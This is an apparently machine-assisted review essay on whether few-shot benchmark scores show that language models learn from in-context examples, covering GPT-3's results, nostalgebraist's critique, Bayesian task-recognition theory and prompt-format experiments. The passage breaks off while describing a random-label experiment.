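# Is a benchmark score evidence of few-shot ability? How prompts, formats and abstract-reasoning tests bear on what language models learn from examples

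## How a text predictor is given a test, and what GPT-3's scores were said to show

Few-shot prompting means giving a language model a few solved examples of a task before the question. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. If the examples improve its answers, the model has few-shot ability, and researchers have disagreed since 2020 about what that ability consists of. The model may learn the task from the examples, or it may have already learned the task during training and use the examples only to identify which task it is being asked to do. A benchmark score is the number of correct answers on a standard set of questions with known answers, and it can be the same in either case.

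The disagreement goes back to GPT-3, the model that Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). To follow the argument, readers need some idea of how to test a program that only predicts text.

### Turning a text predictor into a test-taker

A base model is a language model with one kind of training behind it: predicting the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, across a very large body of text. The Stanford AI Lab, in an introduction to the subject, describes the outcome as a flexible model that can take in any text and produce more that could plausibly come after it. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying these along a passage gives the probability of the passage:

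p(the mouse ate) = p(the) × p(mouse | the) × p(ate | the mouse)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Stanford CS324, a course on large language models, defines it as the exponential of the average of log(1/p) over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. This is roughly the number of equally likely options at each step, so lower is better. GPT-3 scored 20.5 on a standard collection of newspaper text, where the previous best without task-specific training was 35.8.

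A base model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. After "What is the capital of France?" it may well continue with "Paris", but a second quiz question is also plausible. The tester therefore has to write a text whose most likely continuation is the answer. Task coercion is a fair name for recasting a benchmark question so that a text predictor's continuation can count as an answer.

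A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, illustrated the method with capital cities. The short version of his prompt has one line with the question about France and a second line with only "A:", where the model takes over. The long version gives the questions for France, Spain and Lithuania with Paris, Madrid and Vilnius already filled in, and then asks about Brazil. Each solved example is a shot, and K is the number of them, so K is zero in the short prompt and three in the long one. (nostalgebraist counted the unsolved question as well and made it one and four.)

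Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the model was given an instruction in plain English and no examples. One-shot added a single example, and few-shot added as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once, typically 10 to 100. They drew the examples at random from the benchmark's training questions. They called what happens under these conditions in-context learning, and the term is now used for any change in a model's answers that comes from material in the prompt while the weights stay the same. The word "learning" should not be taken to imply that the model learns anything from the prompt.

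The tester also has to turn the model's probabilities into a score. For free-text answers, the model writes a continuation and the tester compares it with the official answer. For multiple choice, the tester computes how probable the model makes each option and picks the highest. This favors short options, which tend to be more probable than long ones regardless of meaning. Brown and colleagues usually corrected for length. On three datasets they instead divided each option's probability by its probability after a neutral cue such as "Answer:", because that scored better on held-out development questions. Where they could, they also chose K by its score on development questions. According to Stanford CS324, there is no principled way to score a candidate answer, only heuristics. A few-shot score therefore depends on several decisions by the tester as well as on the model.

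### What Brown and colleagues claimed

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times more than any earlier language model that used all its weights on every token. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million weights. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, scores rose with model size in all three conditions, but few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot ones. Brown and colleagues took the widening gap as a sign that larger models are better at using what is in the prompt, which was their main claim. They also pointed out that fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, adjusted a model's weights on thousands of labelled examples for each new task, whereas people often manage with a couple of examples or an instruction.

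The results for the largest model varied a great deal from task to task. These are some of the scores that Brown and colleagues reported, in per cent:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | K in the few-shot condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: trivia questions, no reference material | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 64 |
| WebQuestions: questions people typed into Google | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 64 |
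| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 15 |
| SuperGLUE: average of eight language tests (development questions) | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 32 per test |
| Symbol insertion: recover a word with stray symbols between its letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | 100 |
| Reversed words: recover a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100 |

GPT-3's few-shot score on TriviaQA was higher than those of the best fine-tuned systems working under the same restriction. On SuperGLUE's official test questions, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. A fine-tuned BERT-Large, a much smaller Google model from 2018, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0.

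Brown and colleagues called language models "learners" in their title, but wrote in a footnote that their terms "are intended to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch when it reads the prompt or recognises patterns from its training. They used "meta-learning" to cover both. In their discussion of limitations, they described a spectrum. At one end, the training text contains examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. GPT-3's place on the spectrum might differ by task. They thought the ability to translate must come from training, and that unscrambling words and using invented words were the most likely cases of new learning.

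"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argues that GPT-3 learned the word puzzles from the examples in its prompts, because it could rarely do them without examples and such artificial tasks are unlikely to occur in training text, though this was not confirmed. The evidence is weaker than it looks. On symbol insertion, a single example raised the score from 8.3% to 45.4%. One example is rather little to learn a skill from, but it is enough to indicate which of several familiar operations the tester wants. Reversed words also complicate the argument, because a person would see the rule after one or two examples, while a hundred didn't help GPT-3. However, GPT-3 receives text in chunks of several letters, so its difficulty may have been with accessing the spelling rather than finding the rule.

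### Three readings of a few-shot gain

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two ends of that spectrum names and exact definitions. Task learning is the acquisition, from the examples, of a rule for getting from question to answer that the model did not have before. Task recognition is the use of the examples to work out which already known task the tester wants. Their test for pure recognition is whether the pairing of questions with answers matters. Write x₁ … x_K for the example questions, y₁ … y_K for their answers, and x for the new question. If only recognition is at work, then

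p(y | x, the pairs (x₁, y₁) … (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x, the questions x₁ … x_K, the answers y₁ … y_K)

The model would answer the same way if it were given the questions and answers as two unmatched lists. Film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, and a model that saw many examples of that task in training can do it without knowing which label went with which review. A model learning a new rule would need the pairs.

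The capital-cities prompt mostly tests recognition. Nobody could work out the capital of Brazil from those of France, Spain and Lithuania, so the fact must already be in the model's weights, and the examples can only help the model retrieve it. *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, a 2024 paper, uses almost the same material to study recognition. It gives a model "Germany" with the label "Berlin", follows it with "Japan", and looks for signs that the label has brought up the concept of a capital.

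On the definition of Pan and colleagues, recognition also takes in something more modest, which is worth keeping apart. Format compliance is the use of the examples to see what shape of answer will count as right. LAMBADA is the textbook case. The correct answer is always the last word of a sentence, but a text predictor has no way of knowing that the sentence must end there, and it spreads its probability over words that would carry the sentence on. Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank items, with solved ones in front, and GPT-3's accuracy went from 76.2% to 86.4%. It would be odd to say that the model had learned to understand stories better in the course of fifteen examples. The same layout with only one example did worse than no examples at all, and the smallest model fell from 42.7% to 22.0% even with fifteen, so reading a format off examples is evidently something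 that a model can be better or worse at. (The zero-shot prompt had a different layout, so the comparison mixes the effect of the examples with that of the blank.)

GPT-3's score on WebQuestions rose from 14.4% with no examples to 41.5% with sixty-four. This gain must also come mostly from recognizing the task or picking up the answer format, since the examples do not contain the facts that the test questions ask for. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text.

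One of SuperGLUE's eight tests, WiC, requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing earns 50%. GPT-3's zero-shot score on it was zero. A model with no grasp of word meanings would do better than that, so the fault presumably lies in how the prompt drew out the answers or how the testers counted them. With one example, the score implied by the published averages is about 49%, and with 32 examples GPT-3 got 49.4% on the official test, both no better than guessing. The rise on WiC from zero to about 49% accounts for about 6 of the 10.7 points by which the first example raised the SuperGLUE average.

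Each of these readings can explain part of the same gain. The distinction between learning and recognition is also less firm than the equation suggests. Pan and colleagues allow that a model that seems to learn a new rule may be matching the examples to a more abstract pattern from its training, which would make task learning an advanced kind of recognition.

### The critique of May 2020

nostalgebraist wrote his critique within days of the paper's release, as two blog posts that he then combined on the forum LessWrong. He was no sceptic about language models. He had spent a long time retraining GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, on texts of his own choosing, and he ran a bot built on it. His complaint was with the paper.

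He first objected that Brown and colleagues cared about overall scores and not about learning. He thought it would matter a good deal if a model could learn on the fly as people do, and he expected a paper titled "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" to dwell on it. He found many plots of scores against model size but only two of scores against K, the number of examples in the prompt. In the SuperGLUE plot he saw a step up from no examples to one and then "a pretty flat line", while Brown and colleagues described the same curve as steady improvement. The averages fit his description better, rising 10.7 points with the first example and 4.3 over the next thirty-one, and the WiC anomaly accounts for much of the first rise. He admitted that the other plot, for symbol insertion, was more impressive.

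He wrote that GPT-2 had been exciting because it predicted text very well and so displayed a broad command of language. "Coercing it to do well on standard benchmarks" was valuable to him only as a half-comic way of making that point, like an artist showing off by painting with the wrong hand. On this view, a benchmark score is a by-product that depends on how well somebody has disguised the test as a text to be continued, and it becomes less informative once researchers start working towards it. He cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Brown and colleagues described the method in similar terms, listing "forcing the desired task into a prediction problem" among the limits of their approach, but they disagreed with him about how much the resulting scores were worth.

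Brown and colleagues devised the synthetic tasks to separate learning from familiarity, but nostalgebraist found them "insufficiently theorized". His main example was arithmetic, since a model that can add should not need fifty solved sums to identify the task as addition. He was much more impressed by an experiment that got little space in the paper, in which GPT-3 read the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", and then used it in a sentence. GPT-3 succeeded in all six trials, and he could not see why the researchers had stopped there when they had measured about forty less interesting tasks at length.

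### The replies, and what he took back

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting, answered that the critique overlooked a successful prediction. He said the GPT-2 paper had forecast that the same design would become more capable and more general as it grew, and that OpenAI had now confirmed it. nostalgebraist did not dispute this, but said he would have expected as much by extrapolating from the models in between. Another commenter, dxu, replied that this was easy to say afterwards, and that nobody had predicted the shape of the curves for particular tasks.

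The main dispute in the comments on nostalgebraist's post was over the shape of those curves. He argued that the few-shot score had levelled off well below the scores of fine-tuned models on many tasks, and varied too much to show a trend on others. dxu thought a flat stretch might come before a sudden rise, as with a phase change in physics, and listed eight tasks where the score had apparently risen this way, several of them only at the largest model size. They included basic arithmetic, symbol insertion, several parts of SuperGLUE and the third round of ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. nostalgebraist rechecked the graphs and said the jumps were "obviously not distinguishable from noise".

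He was probably right about some of the list. CB, one of the SuperGLUE tests, has 56 development questions, and GPT-3 scored 82.1% against the next smaller model's 66.1%, a difference of nine questions. But the answer fails for others. Between the two largest models, few-shot accuracy rose from 55.5% to 100% on 2,000 two-digit addition problems, and from 27.3% to 67.2% on a symbol insertion test of 10,000 words. On ANLI, the smaller models scored at chance, while GPT-3 closed nearly half the gap between chance and the best known score, a gain several times the 1.2-point standard deviation that Brown and colleagues estimated.

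But a real jump with scale is not by itself evidence of learning from examples. Accuracy on two-digit addition also jumps in the zero-shot condition, from 15.4% to 76.9%, where the model has no examples to learn from. Most of the largest model's improvement there must have come from training. Symbol insertion is better evidence for dxu's side because GPT-3 could hardly do it without examples, though recognition could still explain that result.

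A later comment complicated both positions by reporting that Matt Brockman had closed half of GPT-3's gap on WiC by rewriting the prompt, with no fine-tuning. This makes WiC a poor example of a curve that has levelled off for good, and it supports nostalgebraist's suspicion that these scores measure the prompt as well as the model.

nostalgebraist later reviewed his own post and stood by most of it. He still held that talk of "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion, and that Brown and colleagues had spent most of their effort on reproducing what BERT could already do. He withdrew his grumbling about whether the model deserved the name GPT-3, and the line calling the paper about the least interesting one imaginable on its kind of model. He also admitted to having been too sure that large models are fundamentally like small ones. He still believed it, but he had mistaken it for a settled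 consensus.

His largest admission was that he had misjudged OpenAI's intentions. He had thought few-shot prompting was a laboratory demonstration that nobody would use in practice, and had told the other commenters that people would always prefer fine-tuning. Then OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 as a service that customers operated by writing prompts, which, he wrote, "blindsided" him. He was wrong about this, as prompting became the ordinary way to use a language model. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument about evidence, since a method can be useful before anyone understands why it works. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), where he argues for other methods of testing, he made that argument more sharply. He wrote that a few-shot score mixes the model's success at guessing which task the tester means with its success at doing it, and that bigger models tend to improve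 at both together.

### How testing has changed since

Few people now use a base model. Developers train their models further to follow instructions, so a plain request largely replaces the solved examples that GPT-3 was given, and testers mostly ask their questions without examples. Researchers who want to study the effect of examples alone have had to choose their models carefully. In 2023, Pan and colleagues deliberately used the older versions of GPT-3 that had no instruction training, to compare them fairly with other base models.

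The dispute over whether a system can learn a new rule from a few examples now mostly concerns puzzles made to test this, especially ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that the researcher François Chollet started. Testers' work has also changed since 2020, when they wrote prompts. They now often have to build a harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it can remember and how it acts during a test.

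## Theory: what a few examples can tell a trained model

Suppose a model met many tasks in training and has to work out from a prompt which of them it now faces. The probability it should give to an answer is

p(answer | question, examples) = Σ_T p(T | examples) × p(answer | question, T)

T stands for a task, such as adding two numbers or naming a capital, and Σ_T means summing over all possible tasks. The first factor is the probability that T is the task at hand, given the solved examples. (Strictly, the question is also evidence about the task.) The second is the probability of the answer given that the task is T, so it reflects how well the model does that task. In 2020, nostalgebraist guessed that Brown and colleagues had a similar split in mind, between "knowing how to do it" and "knowing we are doing it right now".

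Examples can raise a score through the first factor alone. Suppose a model answers 90% of a task's questions correctly once it has identified the task, but without examples it gives that task only a 30% chance, and its other guesses about the task never lead to the right answer. Its probability of answering correctly is then 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. If a few examples raise the 30% to 95%, that probability more than triples, to 85.5%, even though the model's accuracy once it has identified the task is still 90%.

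Whether the formula can also describe learning depends on which tasks the sum covers. If it covers only tasks from training, examples can only shift weight among them, which is task recognition. If it covers every rule of some kind, including rules absent from training, shifting weight towards one of those absent rules amounts to learning a new rule. Much of the theory since 2021 concerns which of these two sums a trained model behaves as if it computes.

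### Few-shot gains from recognition alone

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used the first kind of sum to explain why a model trained only to predict text should respond to examples at all. Their explanation starts from the coherence of documents. A Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, and a model predicts it better after inferring what sort of document it is. They called this hidden property a concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model that infers the same concept continues with "Polish".

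For the proof, they supposed that each concept generates text through a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. They also supposed that the language model reproduces its training distribution exactly. Five further assumptions do the rest:

- Only certain hidden states produce the separator between examples, and they produce nothing else.
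- No concept makes the separator much more likely than another does.
- Each example starts roughly as text after a separator would start under the right concept.
- The prompt's concept is one of the concepts in the training data.
- Nothing the prompt needs has zero probability under that concept.

The difficulty is that a prompt is odd text. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every example brings noise from the unnatural join along with its evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues required the evidence to outweigh the noise for every rival concept:

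Σ_j KL_j(right concept ‖ rival) > error at the start of an example + error at the separator

KL_j, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount, in log-probability, by which token j of an example favors the right concept over the rival. When the condition holds, a rival's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and in the limit the model's top answer is the best possible. Tokens in both the questions and the answers count towards the sum, so longer examples help, and the model may identify the task even when the answers are wrong. This is one explanation of why corrupted labels sometimes do little harm.

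Xie and colleagues then trained small models on about ten million tokens of an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. At the smallest vocabulary size, it also rose from 60% to 85% as the network grew from 4 layers to 16. Larger models can therefore do better with examples, as Brown and colleagues reported for GPT-3, even when they are only recognizing concepts from training. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added, much as GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none. When the prompts came from five concepts absent from training, the examples did not help.

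That failure matches the fourth assumption, which excludes new tasks from the theorem. The theorem shows that recognition is enough to produce a few-shot gain, but not whether GPT-3 does anything more. Five concepts is also a very small number to generalize from. The Stanford AI Lab has suggested a partial solution. If a concept is made up of parts, such as a syntax and a subject matter, a model could infer a new combination from parts it has already seen.

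### What a fiftieth example adds

The formula also quantifies nostalgebraist's objection to the fifty solved sums in GPT-3's arithmetic prompts. He asked what the fiftieth sum could rule out that the first forty-nine had not, other than contrived formal systems that look like addition 98% of the time.

Some rules differ from addition on 2% of problems, with a different 2% for each rule. Each correct sum in the prompt eliminates the 2% of these rules that give another answer to that problem. After fifty sums, the odds that the rule is one of these rather than addition fall to 0.98^50, or 36%, of their starting value. Each example provides about 0.03 bits of evidence, where one bit halves the odds, so it would take 228 examples to reduce the odds to 1% of their starting value. For rules that agree with addition on only a tenth of problems, the same reduction takes two examples.

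Ruling out the near misses also improves accuracy very little. A model that used a rule that is right for 98% of sums could gain at most two percentage points by switching to the correct one. A wrong rule fits many examples only if it nearly always gives the right answer. For a model that can already add, the first example or two should therefore produce almost all the improvement, and a large gain from later examples needs another explanation. The model may be slow to use the evidence, perhaps because of the noise that Xie and colleagues describe.

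nostalgebraist saw one other possibility. The model might have a general ability to work with arbitrary formal systems, including "fake arithmetics" in which the plus sign means something else, and then the examples would have real work to do in fixing what the symbols mean. He thought this would be astonishing in a language model and doubted that Brown and colleagues believed it. But there are tasks where the twentieth example really is as informative as the first, and small models can do some of them.

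### Learning a rule that was not in training

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, used a task with twenty unknowns. A rule multiplies each of twenty input numbers by a hidden weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Each solved example gives one equation in the twenty weights, so nobody can determine the rule from fewer than twenty examples. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, from scratch on prompts of this kind and no text. Each of the 32 million prompts used a new random rule.

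Garg and colleagues scaled the error so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. On new rules, the model's error was 0.02 after twenty examples and 0.0006 after forty. Least squares, the textbook method and the best possible one here, reaches zero error after twenty. Memorized training rules can't account for the model's result, because even the closest of the 32 million would leave an error of about 0.2. In another run, they trained the model on only 10,000 different rules. It did nearly as well as before, although the closest of those rules would leave an error of about 0.5.

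Transformers trained on other families of rules did well too. On random decision trees, the error after a hundred examples was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard program for such problems. The comparison favors the transformer because it had trained on exactly this distribution of trees. The transformer trained on linear rules coped when the examples and the question came from different regions of the input space, but its error after forty examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58 when Garg and colleagues tripled the size of the inputs.

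This is the clearest evidence that a transformer with fixed weights can acquire a rule from examples. How far it applies to GPT-3 is less clear, because the small model was trained only on few-shot prompts from one family of rules, whereas GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text. Garg and colleagues left open how much large language models do this. It is also debatable whether the rule was "new", since the model had trained on linear rules millions of times, though not on that particular one.

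Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many rules a model has to see before it can handle others. They used eight weights, up to sixteen examples and some random noise in the answers, and varied the number of training rules from a handful to about a million. They then compared the model with two ideal predictors, which correspond to the two sums. One considers only the training rules w⁽¹⁾, w⁽²⁾ and so on, and averages them according to how well each fits the examples:

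estimate of w = Σ_i aᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with aᵢ proportional to exp(−(squared errors of rule i on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The other predictor is ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise, and it considers every possible set of weights:

estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the example inputs, y their answers, and I is the identity matrix.

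With up to about 64 training rules, the model behaved like the first predictor, excellent on rules from training and poor on new ones. With more rules it moved towards ridge regression, and the effect of extra training data reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below that threshold, more data on the same rules made the model rely more on recall. More data above the threshold made it better at new rules, even though recall would still have predicted the training data more accurately. The threshold roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of weights, which is slow compared with how fast the space of possible rules expands.

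These results partly reconcile the earlier ones. Xie and colleagues trained on five concepts and found that examples did not help with new ones, while Garg and colleagues trained on thousands of rules or more and found that examples helped a great deal. We would expect this difference if there were a threshold, though the tasks were different in kind. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) adds a proof, for a simplified setting, that enough variety lets a model generalize even to kinds of tasks that had zero probability in training.

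### Why models switch, and whether the ability lasts

Recall almost always predicts the training data better, so it is odd that a model should learn anything else. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explained it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treated the model's output as a weighted mix of the two predictors, with weights given by

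log odds of recall over generalizing = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better recall predicts the training data, and ΔC is how much more complicated recall is, since it has to store every task. Early in training N is small, so the simpler general method has the advantage. The first term grows with training, so the model eventually switches to recall. With more tasks, there is more to store and less to gain from storing it, so the switch comes much later. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants and predicted the outputs of small transformers very closely, with an average R² of 0.97 on linear regression, where 1 is a perfect fit.

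They disagreed with Raventós and colleagues on two points. They found a slow drift towards recall even with a large number of tasks, whereas the earlier work had found movement only towards ridge regression. They also rejected the label "non-Bayesian", because ridge regression is the correct inference under a prior that allows any rule. In their view, whether the model counts as Bayesian depends on which prior one assumes it has.

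In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) calculated when a model can learn a new topic from context and when it can recall topics from training, using the data alone and no fitted constants. Their documents are random words drawn from one of D topics, where each topic is a list of word frequencies. For a new topic, the best method is to count the words so far and add one to each count. The amount of training a model needs to pick up this method doesn't depend on D. The model can recall training topics only once the training tokens outnumber D times the vocabulary size. With many topics, the model therefore goes through a long period in which it handles new and familiar topics equally well. After that, its predictions improve on familiar topics and get worse on new ones. One-layer transformers did this on the predicted schedule.

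Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the ability to handle new topics must fade as the training data grows, unless something limits the model's size or training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found what looks like such a limit. They trained small transformers to predict sequences from random Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. When the number of different chains in training passed one threshold, the models generalized at first, then began to recall the chains they had trained on. Above a second, higher threshold, Gibson and colleagues expect generalization to last indefinitely, because the network cannot store so many chains. The second threshold is less certain than the first, because they infer it from how the switch to recall came later and later as the number of chains grew.

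In these experiments, scores on a benchmark of familiar tasks would rise steadily while the model was losing its ability to learn unfamiliar ones. Nobody has shown that this happens in large language models, and their training text may be varied enough to prevent it.

### How separate are recognition and learning?

In Cagnetta and Christensen's model, recognizing one of D known topics takes an amount of text proportional to log D, after which the remaining error falls exponentially. For a new topic, the extra error falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of words read, so halving it takes twice as much text. A tester might hope to see this difference in the scores, since a jump that levels off would suggest the model recognized a known topic, while a slow, steady climb would suggest it was learning a new one.

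Real curves are unlikely to be so tidy. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) derives both behaviors from a single formula by assuming that training tasks come in clusters. The first few examples mostly change the weight on each cluster, which is recognition. Further examples also shift the center of the favored cluster towards the rule in the prompt, which is learning, and there is no sharp boundary between the two processes. In this model, error can also rise before it falls, because a few examples may pick out the wrong cluster. Xie and colleagues had attributed a similar drop in performance to the distracting layout of the prompt, and a dip in a benchmark score would not show which explanation was right.

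A single network can also do both. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as predicting the rolls of biased dice. For dice from training, the network's internal state was close to a weighted average of stored patterns, one for each die, and the weights followed the probabilities in the formula. For new dice, the network used a nearly separate set of internal directions, which appeared only when training was varied enough.

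It is uncertain how well this theory describes a full-sized language model. *AutoElicit* (2024), a study of language models as a source of expert judgement, cites experiments in which language models failed a test that every Bayesian learner should pass when the order of the data carries no information. Such a learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after each possible next observation, weighted by how likely it considers each one. The language models' predictions drifted instead. The formula may still be a useful approximation, but exact calculations like the one about the fiftieth sum describe an ideal Bayesian learner.

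Researchers can tell recall from learning in a small transformer because they wrote the list of training tasks and can calculate what each ideal predictor would answer. No such list exists for a large language model. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide a body of text into tasks, let alone count them. A benchmark score also usually comes from a single value of K, so it doesn't show whether performance jumps early as K increases, as it does with recognition, or climbs slowly, as it does with learning.

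## Experiments that change the number and correctness of the examples

The simplest way to tell the early jump of recognition from the slow climb of learning is to vary K. The scores that Brown and colleagues reported for GPT-3 make it possible to divide each gain between the first example and all the later ones. The scores below are in per cent and the gains in percentage points:

| Task | Score with no examples | Gain from the first example | Gain from the later examples |
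|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 22.7 | 0.4 |
| SuperGLUE average (development questions) | 58.2 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Symbol insertion | 8.3 | 37.1 | 21.8 |
| Letter cycling: recover "inevitably" from "lyinevitab" | 3.7 | 18.0 | 16.2 |
| SAT analogies: find two words related in the same way as a given pair | 53.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |

With one solved sum in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition rose to 99.6%. This is consistent with the model recognizing a task it had already learned, although a score so close to 100% left almost no room for more examples to help.

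Four-digit addition is harder to explain. GPT-3 could usually add two-digit numbers without examples, so it evidently didn't need them to interpret a plus sign, yet the later sums helped more than the first. It may have learned something from them about handling long numbers. Another possible explanation builds on nostalgebraist's remark that GPT-3 learned to imitate thousands of writers, some of them ignorant or careless. Predicting their text well includes predicting their mistakes. A page with fifty correct sums probably comes from someone who can add, so the model may add more accurately when it continues such a page.

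GPT-3's SuperGLUE score rises little after the first example, but small gains on that scale can matter. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat a BERT-Large model fine-tuned on 125,000. Going from one example to eight raised GPT-3's score about as much as half a million extra training examples raised BERT's.

Brown and colleagues published a full curve for symbol insertion. Scores rose faster with K in larger models, whether or not the prompt also described the task in English. Better recognition could also produce this pattern, as it did in Xie and colleagues' small models.

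### Better prompts without examples

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) asked whether GPT-3 needed the examples. They tested this on French-to-English translation because a handful of sentence pairs can teach very little French. If the examples help, the model must already have most of the knowledge it needs to translate.

They compared three prompts. One copied the layout in the GPT-3 paper. The second only put "French:" before the source phrase and "English:" before the space for the translation. The third introduced the answer as the flawless work of a masterful French translator. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation, from 0 to 100. Babbage and Curie are two of the smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to customers.

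| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout from the GPT-3 paper | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Layout from the GPT-3 paper | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Layout from the GPT-3 paper | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Switching Curie to the colon prompt raised its score by 14.6 points with no examples. Ten examples in the original layout raised it by 9.2 points, and adding ten examples to the colon prompt made almost no difference. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the examples had mainly served to locate a task that GPT-3 had already learned. They called this task location, which is much the same idea as task recognition.

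The evidence is narrower than the conclusion. Reynolds and McDonell had a small budget and reported scores for only one language pair. On Babbage, the colon prompt without examples did slightly worse than ten examples in the original layout. They also could not run the 64 examples that Brown and colleagues had used, and the published 64-example scores are higher than any of theirs. They matched Curie to the GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights, which scored 38.3 with 64 examples. Later researchers have put Curie at 6.7 billion weights, and the GPT-3 model of that size scored 36.4. The colon prompt recovered about 69% of the published gain from examples if Curie has 13 billion weights, and about 85% if it has 6.7 billion. These figures are rough because Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce the published scores exactly. The remaining few points could come from learning, or from a request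 that was still not quite clear.

Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered the score by more than five points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that GPT-3 was treating the example as the start of a story that the next phrase continued. Ten examples made it clearer that the phrases were unrelated.

### Answers that GPT-3 never attempted

A blogger called janus extended these experiments in *Language models are 0-shot interpreters*, which nostalgebraist quotes and summarizes. While trying to reproduce the translation scores, janus noticed that when GPT-3 failed without examples, it often didn't translate at all, and instead produced a blank line, repeated the French phrase or wrote a different French phrase. An average score doesn't show this, because a mixture of perfect translations and blanks can have the same average as a set of mediocre translations.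 janus tested whether the zero-shot prompts mostly made GPT-3 less likely to attempt a translation, and the results seemed to confirm it.

The score on a test of this kind is a product of two numbers:

score = share of items attempted × accuracy on the items attempted

A model that attempts 60% of the items and gets 90% of its attempts right scores 54% (0.6 × 0.9). If a few examples lead it to attempt every item, and it still gets 90% right, its score rises by 36 points to 90% without any gain in skill. Another model might attempt every item from the start and get 54% right. If examples raised its score to 90%, its skill would have improved, but a table of scores would look the same for both models.

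Counting attempts solves most but not all of this problem, because the items that the model skipped may be the harder ones. If it gets only 60% of the newly attempted items right, its overall score is 78%, and its accuracy on attempted items has fallen from 90% to 78% even though it is as skilled as before. A fairer comparison uses only the items that the model attempts under both prompts.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much non-attempts could explain in the translation test. If every attempt by Curie scored 33.3 BLEU and every non-attempt scored zero, Curie would have to attempt a translation 56% of the time to score 18.7 with the original zero-shot prompt. This is only an illustration, because BLEU is not a simple average. The problem is familiar in later translation research. *Anti-LM Decoding for Zero-shot In-context Machine Translation* (2023) groups empty outputs with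 outputs in the wrong language as "failure to translate", and tries to prevent them by changing how the software picks words from the model's probabilities.

janus's tests also bear on the steeper curves for larger models. They included a control prompt with no information about the task. Compared with smaller models, larger ones got a greater share of their few-shot score from the plain request and a smaller share from the examples. So larger models may get more out of examples, but they also need them less. nostalgebraist compared the original claim to praising a friend's sharp hearing on the grounds that she always catches what you say the second time.

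### Examples with the wrong answers

Wrong answers in the examples break the pairing of questions and answers, which a model needs only if it is learning a new rule.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the answers in the examples with labels chosen at random from the task's possible labels. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally using 16 examples. They tested each model with both the direct method, which picks the label that is most probable given the text, and the channel method, which picks the label that makes the text most probable.

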